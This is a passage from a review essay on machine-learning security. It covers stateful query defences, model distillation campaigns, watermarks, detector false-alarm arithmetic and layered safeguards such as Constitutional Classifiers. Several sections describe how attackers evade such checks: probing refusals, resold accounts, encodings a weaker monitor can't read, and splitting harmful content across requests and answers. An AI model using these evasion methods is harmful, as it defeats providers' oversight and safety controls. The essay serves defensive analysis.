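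| Defence | Task | Unadapted, best of six | Adapted, worst of six | Adapted, best of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 81% | 99% |
| Blacklight | ImageNet | 0% | 38% | 100% |
| Blacklight | Celebrity faces | 0% | 73% | 100% |
| PIHA | CIFAR-10 | 29% | 67% | 99% |
| PIHA | ImageNet | 28% | 46% | 100% |
| PIHA | Celebrity faces | 39% | 70% | 100% |
| IIoT-SDA | Malware | 91% | 30% | 100% |

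The defences refused queries that were too similar to earlier ones and answered the rest. By observing which queries were refused, attackers learned enough about the similarity test to avoid it. They didn't need to know beforehand which defence was in use, or whether there was one at all.

Blacklight's results are the most striking because it had completely stopped all six unadapted attacks. PIHA had let some of them through, and one unadapted attack nearly always beat the malware detector. Not every adapted attack worked well, but an attacker can choose the best one. Most of these rates come from only 100 inputs each. When the researchers repeated the CIFAR-10 test of Blacklight with 1,000 images, the adapted attacks succeeded between 83% and 99% of the time.

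The defences increased the number of queries an attacker needed, but not by much. One attack on CIFAR-10 needed about 900 queries against an undefended model and about 1,500 against Blacklight. Commercial services typically charged $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries, so this added less than a dollar to the cost of each altered image. The largest increase in cost was about $18, for an attack on ImageNet in which the attacker saw only labels and tried to make the model choose a particular wrong class.

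In a small additional test on 100 film reviews, Blacklight reduced the success rate of a synonym-substitution attack from 100% to 0%. A simple adapted attack succeeded 78% of the time, but it changed a fifth of the words on average, which a human reader might well notice.

### The price of a stricter threshold

A provider can make the similarity test stricter by raising its threshold, τ. The attacker's queries then have to be further apart, which makes them less informative. But more queries from honest users will also fall within the threshold, so the share of them that the system wrongly refuses, F(τ), increases. Let τ* be the threshold at which an attacker's queries have to be too far apart to help. The defence works only if the provider can accept a false alarm rate of F(τ*).

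Feng and colleagues raised Blacklight's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7. The false alarm rate on about a million ordinary images rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. For these attacks, τ* must therefore be higher than 0.7. At 0.7, a service that receives a million ordinary images a day would already refuse about 9,000 of them.

Other changes to the design didn't help much. Blacklight still let through 99% of the attempts by one adapted attack when it used one common image-matching method as its feature extractor, and 96% when it used another. Blacklight and PIHA together reduced the success rates of the six attacks to between 63% and 95%, but combining defences raises more false alarms than using either alone.

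A system could also return a random answer instead of a refusal, so that attackers can't tell when the system has noticed them. Feng and colleagues expect that attackers could still detect this from the pattern of answers. Random answers would also harm honest users, since someone who submitted the same picture twice might get a wrong label the second time.

Even a perfect similarity test would miss some evasion attacks. Papernot and colleagues showed in 2016 that an attacker can prepare an altered picture on a substitute model and then send it to the service in a single query. Feng and colleagues left such attacks out of their tests because stateful defences aren't designed to stop them.

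### Recognising a copy

Stateful defences are less suited to detecting imitation, because a copier doesn't need to send near-duplicate queries, and varied ones usually produce better training material. A provider therefore has to look for broader signs, such as an unusual volume of requests about a few valuable skills. In *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) list detection of unusual queries, altered answers, watermarks and differential privacy among the available defences. They describe a trade-off between protection and service quality, and consider current theory insufficient to quantify how far defences can limit extraction.

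Watermarks are meant to identify text after it has left the service. In a well-known scheme that Zhou and colleagues describe, the software uses the previous token to select a "green list" containing a fraction γ of the vocabulary, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose a token from that list. Someone who knows how the lists are formed can count the green tokens in a text of T tokens and calculate

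z = (green tokens − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

For example, if γ is one half, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. If a text contains 130, z is about 4.2, a value that unmarked text would reach less than once in 50,000 cases. At least one production chatbot uses a watermark called SynthID-Text.

A watermark doesn't prevent anyone from collecting answers, and at best it gives the provider uncertain evidence of where a text came from. Zhou and colleagues cite an attack in which queries revealed enough to remove some watermarks or forge them on other text. If people can forge a watermark, finding it in a competitor's training data proves much less.

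Providers can also train a model to give a secret answer to a secret question, so that they can recognise the model if someone steals its weights. This is less useful against a competitor who trains a new model on the original's ordinary answers, because the competitor would probably never ask the secret question, so the new model wouldn't learn the secret answer.

### The copying campaigns of 2026

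In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models in order to imitate them.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other models' answers, and avoiding politically sensitive subjects |
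| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Programming, data analysis, tool and computer use, and image understanding |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and the use of tools |

Anthropic wrote that a request could look ordinary on its own but suspicious when very similar ones arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It linked the accounts to the laboratories through network addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and synchronised their requests.

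Providers can also limit answers by hiding a model's reasoning steps, which are useful training material, and showing only the result. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek tried to get around this limit by asking Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning too. Anthropic responded with software to detect such requests.

Anthropic later attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. This was about nine times the total it had reported for the other three laboratories. The average was about 43,000 exchanges per account, compared with fewer than 700 in the earlier campaigns. Per-account limits would have had to be very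 low to stop the earlier campaigns, though these averages may hide big differences between accounts.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers distillation and six other kinds of misuse, including fraud and cyber operations. Its cases date from December 2025 to August 2026. Only one, a distillation case, involved the company's most capable classes of model, Fable and Mythos.

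The US government made similar accusations that month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), which named the four companies above as well as StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that distillation was at the core of their model development.

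Outsiders can't check most of this, because the evidence is in the providers' private records. Anthropic competes with the accused laboratories, and it used its February statement to argue for export controls on chips. None of the three laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

Some of the dates in the agencies' account must also be wrong. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and R1 was first released early that year. DeepSeek published later versions of its models, which might explain part of the discrepancy.

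Even if every attribution is correct, the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the copied answers improved anyone's model. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* similarly notes that the disclosures don't measure the role of distillation in China's AI sector as a whole.

### Account checks and resold access

A provider can try to stop one person from opening thousands of accounts by making accounts harder to get. Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types it said attackers had exploited most often. It also built tools to detect coordination between accounts, and shares technical evidence with other laboratories, cloud companies and authorities. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with far more use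 than one person could plausibly need.

Resellers make these checks less effective. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but resellers there do, using large networks of accounts with Anthropic and with cloud platforms that offer its models. When Anthropic closes one account, the reseller replaces it with another. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy the model with requests from unrelated customers. The provider can verify who opened an account, but that person may have no connection with whoever wrote the requests.

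The agencies describe the same grey market, whose resellers are known as "transfer stations". They say the companies spread requests over several routes and switch automatically when a provider blocks one. Sharing evidence may help providers, because a campaign that looks small to each of them may look much larger when they combine their records.

Laboratories may also be able to avoid contact with the provider by buying other people's conversations with its model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, argues that direct campaigns may be simple enough to stop, but that these purchases remain hard to prevent. The provider would see only its customers' ordinary conversations.

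The agencies also recommend that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers to make them less useful for training. A copier who doesn't notice has no reason to change accounts. But the agencies report that the companies test the quality of the answers they collect, partly to detect such countermeasures.

Secretly degrading answers could also harm honest customers. A customer suspected by mistake would pay full price for worse answers and, unlike someone refused service, would not know to complain. Zhou and colleagues define service integrity as a close match between the model a customer has contracted for and the one that answers. Secretly degraded answers would breach it, and customers have few ways to detect this.

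### What a higher cost achieves

Most of these measures make the attack more expensive but not impossible. How much that helps depends on whether the attacker pays once or repeatedly. Evasion often has to be repeated for each image. An extra dollar per image would add a million dollars to the cost of getting a million forbidden pictures past a filter, but would hardly discourage someone with only one. Stateful defences may therefore be worthwhile against large-scale abuse even though they fail against individual attacks.

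A copier pays once and can then use the new model indefinitely, so the cost of copying has to be compared with the value of the whole model, which is enormous for a leading language model. The copier can also use the copy to prepare other attacks out of the provider's sight. Small increases in the price of copying are therefore unlikely to deter a company that would otherwise have to spend far more on its own research.

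Attacks that need more queries take longer and leave more evidence. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, which gave Anthropic a chance to respond early. But the campaign had collected 13 million exchanges, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours. The much larger Alibaba campaign came after Anthropic had announced its countermeasures. This doesn't prove that the countermeasures failed, because Anthropic can count only what it detects, and it may have become better at detection.

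Slowing an attack helps most when the secret soon loses its value. A provider that releases a better model every few months may lose little if a competitor needs half a year to imitate the old one. But medical records stay sensitive for decades, so a limit that only slows membership inference gives much less protection to the patients whose records trained a model.

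## Why are attacks easier to publish than defences are to deploy?

Researchers can publish an attack once they find a single failure. To get a defence into a commercial service, its designers must convince others that few failures remain, avoid disrupting honest users and, in most cases, get the provider's help. Part of this difference is logical, and no change in how researchers work could remove it. Much of the rest comes from who controls the service and what a defence costs to run.

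### One failure is enough

An attack paper on altered inputs claims that the model gets x + δ wrong for some input x and some permitted change δ. The most ambitious defence papers claim that the model gets x + δ right for every x and every permitted δ. A single example, which anyone with access to the model can check, proves the attack claim and disproves the defence claim. Failed attacks can't prove the defence claim, no matter how many there are.

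A defence also becomes less likely to remain unbroken over time, as more teams study it. If ten teams each have an independent one-in-five chance of breaking it, the probability that it survives all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. By contrast, an attack paper's findings remain true of the model tested even after the provider has fixed the flaw.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) objects to dismissing a defence because one attack succeeds. It argues that elsewhere in computer security, a defence is worth having if it hampers the attacker at some step or gives the operator time to react. If a designer claims only that a filter makes attacks ten times as expensive, one successful attack does not refute the claim unless that attack was cheap. Designers who make stronger claims are at a greater disadvantage because more attacks would count as counterexamples.

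### Do the incentives favour attacks?

Zhang argues that the way researchers reward each other's work adds to this disadvantage. The argument rests partly on evidence and partly on conjecture.

Part of the reason is that every new model or interface gives attackers something new to break, and one new failure is often enough for a paper, whereas a defence must hold up against attacks designed to defeat it. Zhang cites a review that describes a surge of membership inference research after the release of the GPT models, much of it poorly tested. This shows that attack papers follow new models quickly, but the review didn't compare how quickly defence papers follow.

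Zhang also argues that reviewers judge attacks and defences by different standards. An attack may need to succeed only once under favourable conditions, but a defence has to work across many models and datasets without making the models less useful. Eykholt and colleagues provide some evidence. They found 21 attack papers and 4 defence papers on evasion at two leading security conferences in 2023. They also describe two defence papers that another conference rejected in 2020. A reviewer dismissed one as a clever way of hiding gradients, without presenting an attack that broke it. The other defence had already undergone adaptive tests when a reviewer asked for them, and a question about how to design stronger tests went unanswered.

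These cases show that such rejections happen, but without submission figures, nobody can tell whether reviewers reject defences more often than attacks. The reviewers also had reason to be suspicious, since nearly every defence retested had been broken. The standard can't be uniformly strict, since only 5 of the 20 defences of model behaviour that Zhou and colleagues reviewed came with a full adaptive test, while 7 came with a partial one and 8 with none.

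Zhang's claims about prestige have the least support. Zhang says readers see an attack as a discovery about how models work and a defence as a repair that someone will soon undo. That is plausible, but Zhang offers no reviewer survey or acceptance rates. The leading machine learning conferences publish slightly more defences than attacks, so the preference can't be universal.

An attack can cost less than the defence against it. Researchers with a laboratory and off-the-shelf equipment can copy a neural network by taking physical measurements of the chip it runs on. Preventing this may require a redesigned chip, and a university can propose the design but can't put it into production. Zhang acknowledges that other leaks have simpler software fixes, though even these need careful tuning to keep the model useful.

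Companies have little reason to publish their defences. One review that Zhang cites reports being "not aware of industry defense solutions" for several kinds of model extraction, though some may exist. Public counts therefore understate the number of defences in use, and outsiders can't tell by how much.

Zhang considers the objection that a young field ought to produce mostly attacks, because nobody can defend against dangers they haven't discovered. Attack research can also show that a danger is smaller than people thought, as happened with some methods for reconstructing training data. Zhang replies that researchers have studied evasion, extraction and membership inference for years, and that the gap widened while the field was growing. The objection is more convincing for newer subjects such as side channels, where the four attack and measurement studies that Zhou and colleagues reviewed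 all date from 2024 or 2025.

### Who can install a defence

Anyone with an account can attack a live service, but outsiders can't install a defence inside it. Zhou and colleagues found that 45 of their 70 attack and measurement studies (64.3%) included a production service, compared with 15 of 50 defence studies (30.0%). They also recorded who would have to install each defence, and combining this with the study counts explains most of the gap.

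| Who has to install it | Defences | Tested on a production service | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer alone | 20 | 12 (60%) | Filters around the model, removal of private details from requests, limits on an agent's tools |
| The provider | 30 | 3 (10%) | Further training, encrypted computation, watermarks |

Researchers used production services to test customer-installed defences almost as often as they used them to test attacks. The shortfall in defence testing comes from defences that need the provider's involvement, only three of which were tested on production services. These are OpenAI's method for training models to rank instructions by their source, Anthropic's set of filters called Constitutional Classifiers, and Google's SynthID-Text watermark. All three companies run such services themselves.

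Speed is an obstacle as well as access. Of the 30 defences that need the provider, eight compute on encrypted data, and only two of those have run on a model with at least 7 billion parameters. One took about five minutes to produce each token, so a provider would have little reason to try it on paying customers.

A production test of a customer's defence may mean only that researchers placed their own software around a commercial model and sent it test requests. Such a test doesn't show that a company has used the defence with real customers.

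The party that can install a defence may not be the one that needs it. With decoy problems, for instance, the customer may have to pay for the extra tokens, while the provider controls the software that could limit the damage. Providers have some reasons to act, such as their reputation and the load on their machines, but their interests don't fully match their customers'.

### What a defence costs in daily use

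Some defences make a model less accurate. Eykholt and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training and measured the percentage of images each version labelled correctly.

| Training | Unaltered images | White-box attack | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.07 | 2.25 | 42.67 |
| Adversarial | 82.60 | 51.59 | 81.32 |

Adversarial training nearly doubled accuracy under the black-box attack but lost 10.47 percentage points on unaltered images. If a share q of all images are black-box attacks, it increases the total number of correct answers only when

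38.65q > 10.47(1 − q),

which means that q must be more than about 21%. If one image in 10,000 were an attack, the provider would mislabel about 2,700 more ordinary images for every attack that the training prevented. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful. A service that checks identities might accept many extra errors to stop one impostor, but a service that sorts holiday photographs would not.

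Other defences cause delay. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, audited their own defence for assistants that use outside tools. Its most thorough check, a review by a second language model, took 2.5 seconds and ran on 32.6% of requests, which added an average of 0.8 seconds per request. The review turned 1,492 referrals to a human into refusals but flagged no additional requests. A simpler defence they describe adds only 3 to 4 milliseconds, but it matches text patterns without analysing meaning.

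Checks also use computing power. According to Zhou and colleagues, an improved version of Constitutional Classifiers needed 23.7% more computation and raised the refusal rate on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Protections can also stop assistants from completing tasks. In another study that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş cite, a full set of protections reduced the share of tasks assistants completed from 93.5% to 78.4%.

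### Why most alarms can be false

The rarer attacks are, the larger the share of a detector's alarms that are false. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. A million requests then contain 100 attacks, of which the detector catches 95. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, or 9,999, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real.

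In general, if q is the share of requests that are attacks, t the share of attacks caught and f the share of harmless requests flagged, then

share of alarms that are real = qt / (qt + (1 − q)f).

With q and t unchanged, lowering f makes a large difference:

| Harmless requests flagged | False alarms per million requests | Attacks caught | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
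| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 48.7% |

The true share of attacks varies between services, and during an organised campaign it may be much higher than one in 10,000.

Laboratory tests can hide the problem because attacks make up much of the test data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, used one collection with 585 harmless texts and 432 attacks. On that collection, the detector in the example would raise about 410 true alarms and 6 false ones, so almost every alarm would be real. Researchers therefore increasingly measure how many attacks a detector catches at a fixed, low rate of false alarms. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) uses rates as low as 0.1%.

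Some detectors do badly by this standard. *PromptShield* (2025) tested an existing detector, PromptGuard, at its default setting. PromptGuard caught 22.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless requests. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, it would catch about 23 attacks per million requests and raise about 30,000 false alarms. The researchers doubted that any provider would want to deploy it. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), however, reports a defence with a false alarm rate of 5.7% and describes the trade-off as acceptable for most applications.

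False alarms are more disruptive for agents because agents read many texts during one task. If a detector has an independent 1% chance of flagging each of 20 harmless texts, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

Raising the detector's threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. It helps least when the detector scores harmless text as highly as an attack. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found that detectors rated some ordinary security documents as almost certain attacks, although the documents contained no instruction to override anything. The paper suggests that the detectors may have learned to react to security vocabulary, but it didn't test this explanation directly.

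A provider must also choose the threshold before knowing what traffic will arrive. *Passing the Test You Trained On* set its thresholds on the same harmless texts it used to test the detectors, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) recommends setting thresholds on realistic user traffic and checking each family of attacks separately. AUROC, a common measure of how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless requests, doesn't show how many attacks the detector catches when false alarms have to be rare.

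A defence's false alarm rate can even depend on how a false alarm is defined. The defence that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş audited could allow a request, refuse it or refer it to a human. Without the second language model, its false alarm rate was 11.70% if referrals counted as alarms and 1.51% if only refusals did. A service that reports only the lower figure leaves out the harmless requests that a human would have to review, which are about 10% of the total.

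Detectors can still be useful despite this arithmetic. A provider can run a fast detector on every request and a slower check only on the requests it flags. In the original example, the slower check would examine 10,094 requests instead of a million. If it wrongly confirmed 1% of the false alarms, about 100 would remain. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes, because two detectors that both react to security vocabulary would flag the same harmless documents.

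### Defences that interfere with one another

A service faces several kinds of attack at once, so it may need several defences. But a defence against one attack can make another attack easier. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) surveyed such side effects in *SoK* and proposed that many come from overfitting and memorisation. For example, a defence that makes the model memorise more tends to make membership inference easier. *Amulet* (2025) notes that adversarial training can worsen both privacy and fairness.

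Defences can also weaken each other. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 defences in more than 700 ways on a small image classifier. It compared 15 pairs with earlier research and found conflicts in 8. One of these pairs combined watermarking with adversarial training. The watermark was a set of unusual training examples that the owner could later use to recognise the model, and adversarial training tends to suppress such watermarks.

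Some conflicts depended on when the designers applied a defence. Removing suspicious records before adversarial training improved protection against both kinds of attack, but repairing the finished model instead conflicted with adversarial training. When the model also had certain later defences, removing suspicious records generally worked better before adding a watermark than afterwards. This may be because the watermark examples look suspicious, so a later clean-up deletes some of them.

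Predicting such conflicts is difficult. Sharma and colleagues describe a 2024 method that predicted no conflict between adversarial training and backdoor removal, but its designers then found one in their experiments. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical as defences are added, since ten defences can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, even ignoring order.

These results come from one small model and one set of images, so they don't show how often defences for language models interfere with one another. Sharma and colleagues also kept each defence's original training settings and counted any resulting loss as a conflict, so better tuning might remove some conflicts.

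### Is engineering the real bottleneck?

These costs and conflicts support another objection that Zhang discusses, which is that there may already be enough ideas for defences but too little engineering to turn them into working protection. If so, better software, maintenance and testing would help more than further papers.

Sharma and colleagues found some evidence for this when they tried to collect defences for their experiments. Of the 35 they selected, 11 had no public code. They tried to run 20 of the others, and 6 had faults they couldn't repair. Several of the 14 that worked needed updated software or small changes before they would work with other defences. For example, one listed suspicious records but didn't remove them, so the next program in the chain couldn't use its output.

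Zhang accepts that engineering may be the main problem in some areas, but argues that private engineering doesn't give researchers a shared understanding of what works. The objection also applies better to some defences than to others, because engineers can reduce delay or repair old code but can't fix a detector that an adaptive attack reliably defeats.

### How realistic are the attacks?

If researchers exaggerate attacks, companies may be right to leave out some defences. Eykholt and colleagues examined a 2023 paper in which a hospital employee evades a system that detects improper access to patient records. The attacker, a doctor or nurse, would need white-box access to the detection model. In the limited-information version of the attack, they would also need to know 30% of the week's access requests, or about 24,700. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor would see about 140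 patients a week and would have to work out the rest of those requests. An employee with enough access to do all this could probably bypass the detector altogether.

Their estimate is rough because it assumes one access request per patient, and they chose the paper themselves as a typical example. But others make similar criticisms. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, point out that researchers often study a model in isolation, while companies use it as one part of a larger system. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) adds that academics without malicious intent carried out some of the best-known "real-world" attacks, so it is unclear who would want to repeat them.

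Actual attackers often use simpler methods than the published ones. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examines a phishing detector in commercial use and reports a small number of web pages that seemed designed to fool it. These pages relied on blurring, cropping and misspelling, not on any published attack. The paper also describes Facebook's spam detection, in which a machine learning model comes late in a long series of checks on automation and access, so an attacker who fails an earlier check never reaches the model.

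Qayyum, who led the 2020 review of cloud services, later co-wrote *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (Al-Maliki, Qayyum and colleagues, 2023), which concluded that such attacks had not posed a significant threat to complex systems outside the laboratory. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion detection systems. It argues that outsiders can't see these models' gradients or freely query them, so many expensive defences against gradient-based attacks bring little benefit.

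Attackers don't need gradients to find the same weaknesses. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that they could make random changes to a file and keep whichever work best. Successful evasion may also go unnoticed, so a lack of known cases is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

The criticism is also much less persuasive for language models, because simple attacks often work on them. A jailbreak or a planted instruction can consist of ordinary sentences. Zhou and colleagues cite a study that found 212 malicious services for sale on underground markets. The services' operators had either jailbroken commercial models or used models without safeguards. Language model providers therefore have good evidence of real attackers, whereas a company that classifies images may reasonably want more evidence before accepting a ten-point loss of accuracy.

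### What practitioners know and use

Surveys suggest that many companies knew little about these attacks. In 2020, a team at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations and found that most of their machine learning engineers and security staff lacked the skills to protect their models. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) reported that almost 90% of organisations in a recent survey, probably Microsoft's, said they weren't equipped to protect their models.

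Later studies found a similar lack of knowledge. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites one in which almost two thirds of practitioners considered security important, but 24% had heard of none of the common attacks they were asked about. It also reports that practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft, while most research on attacks concerns evasion. Companies may therefore not use some published defences because they don't consider the problem those defences address urgent.

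Newer surveys are small. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) questioned 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. Concern about attacks was associated with education or work experience in security, but not with a background in machine learning. This is weak evidence, because the sample is so small and the p-values for work experience were close, at 0.035 for security and 0.056 for machine learning, even though only the first is below the usual cut-off of 0.05.

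*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) asked staff who monitor organisations for cyberattacks about their use of language models. Nearly all of them recommended having a model consult retrieved documents before it answers, but only one reported doing so. Some proposed fine-tuning, but none had tried it. Both measures are meant to reduce a model's errors and people's overreliance on it, so the results are weak evidence about defences against attackers, but they show that security professionals can favour a safeguard they haven't used. One participant said that employees had got around their organisation's rules by forwarding data to private e-mail accounts so that they could use ChatGPT.

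## How well do the providers' own safeguards hold?

Providers protect their leading language models with several safeguards, because any single one will sometimes fail. The strongest combinations of safeguards now stop nearly all ready-made attacks, and breaking through can take an expert hours instead of minutes. But experts who adapt their attacks still tend to succeed, and some well-known models remain easy to break.

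### The layers around a commercial model

The main safeguards act at different points, so each can stop attacks that another misses:

| Safeguard | What it can stop | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Plainly harmful requests | Harmful requests in disguise |
| Classifiers on requests and answers | Harmful answers from a model that an attacker has tricked | Text in a form the classifier can't interpret |
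| Limits on tools and access | Harmful actions, even by a model that follows an attacker | Harmful advice, which needs no tools |
| Account enforcement | Long series of suspicious requests | Early attempts from a new account |
| Bug bounties and rapid patching | Attacks that somebody reports | Attacks that nobody reports |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes such a system for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests and added classifiers, some of which read the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. The company also looks for misuse afterwards, and a team responds to newly reported attacks at any hour.

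Anthropic protects Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, in a similar way. When a classifier blocks a request about hacking, the software notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8 (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Claude Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gives it only to selected organisations.

Limits on tools matter most for agents. Some customers isolate untrusted content from the tools, but a simpler limit is to make the agent ask its user before certain actions, such as a purchase. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of this rule in simulated workplace software, where ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions made mistakes likely. The rule reduced unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra, because better training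 had already prevented most of the mistakes that the rule would have caught. A safeguard that prevents many mistakes by one model may therefore prevent few by its successor.

### When the layers fail together

The benefit of a second safeguard depends on how many attacks it misses and, just as much, on how many of those the first safeguard also misses. Suppose safety training misses 10% of attacks and a classifier misses 5%. If their failures are independent, 0.5% of attacks get past both (0.1 × 0.05). If every attack that gets past the classifier also gets past the safety training, 5% get past both, ten times as many.

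Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts succeeded against an unprotected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 4.4% did once classifiers checked its requests and answers. The classifiers therefore stopped about 95% of the attacks that the model's training had missed, so few got past both. However, this was a static test, because Anthropic had prepared the prompts in advance.

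Attackers can also look for ways to make several safeguards fail at once. Anthropic's first classifiers checked requests and answers separately, and attackers found ways to make each look harmless on its own. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that an attacker might also converse with a capable model in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model can't interpret. Upgrading the model without upgrading the monitor could then make the service less secure.

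The software that connects the layers can fail too. During one of Anthropic's tests, a mistake let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer as harmful.

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trained its classifiers, starting from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules on which subjects the model may and may not discuss. The rules might permit school chemistry, for instance, but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals.

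A language model without safety training writes requests on all these subjects, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software then creates more examples by translating these, rephrasing them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model invents further attacks from descriptions of existing methods. The researchers add many ordinary harmless requests to reduce false alarms, then use the whole collection to fine-tune one language model to classify requests and another to classify answers.

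The answer classifier has to work while the model is still writing, because users expect to see text immediately. After each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the software cuts off the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. For an answer of T tokens, training minimises

λ·L(next token) + Σ L(y, pₖ), summed over k = 1, …, T.

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and pₖ is the estimate after k tokens. The second term compares every estimate with y, so the classifier learns to recognise early whether an answer will be harmful. The first term, weighted by λ, preserves the classifier's general ability to predict text.

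A provider can cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating new training examples, without waiting for real attacks. The rules also define forbidden material by subject rather than wording, but the examples still contain only the ways of disguising it that the designers or their software produced.

### Three rounds of human attacks

People have attacked successive versions of the system in three large tests. In each test, they looked mainly for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions on a subject. Providers worry most about universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and someone without expertise would need reliable help with most of them.

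| Version | Attackers | Estimated hours | Forbidden questions | Best result for the attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 183 active participants | Over 3,000 | 10 | 6 answered in full detail |
| Public demonstration, February 2025 | 339 participants who passed at least one question | 3,700 | 8 | All 8 answered with one universal jailbreak |
| Constitutional Classifiers++, 2026 | Testers who made 198,000 attempts | 1,700 | 8 | One serious weakness, but no universal jailbreak |

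For the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The ten questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got answers to all ten, even at half the detail an unrestricted model would give. The 3,000-hour figure is conservative. Sharma, Tong and colleagues estimated 4,720 hours from usage logs, with a 90% confidence interval of about 3,200 to 7,400.

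The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version raised refusals by 0.38 points, which was not statistically significant in the sample of 5,000 conversations that Anthropic examined, and had a computing overhead of 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of attacks were on the prototype, so they don't show how robust the later version was. The evidence for that version came from automated tests.

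In the public demonstration on chemical weapons, the system held for five days. Four participants passed all eight questions during the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. Anthropic argues the demonstration was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated users who kept triggering them.

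The successor uses an "exchange" classifier that reads the answer together with the request, which addresses the weakness of judging them separately. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this more than halved successful attacks but needed 50% more computation. To save computation, the final system works in two stages. First, a probe screens every exchange. The probe is a very simple classifier that reads activations the model has already computed. Suspicious exchanges then go to a combination of the probe and a separate classifier, which made different mistakes from the probe in Anthropic's tests.

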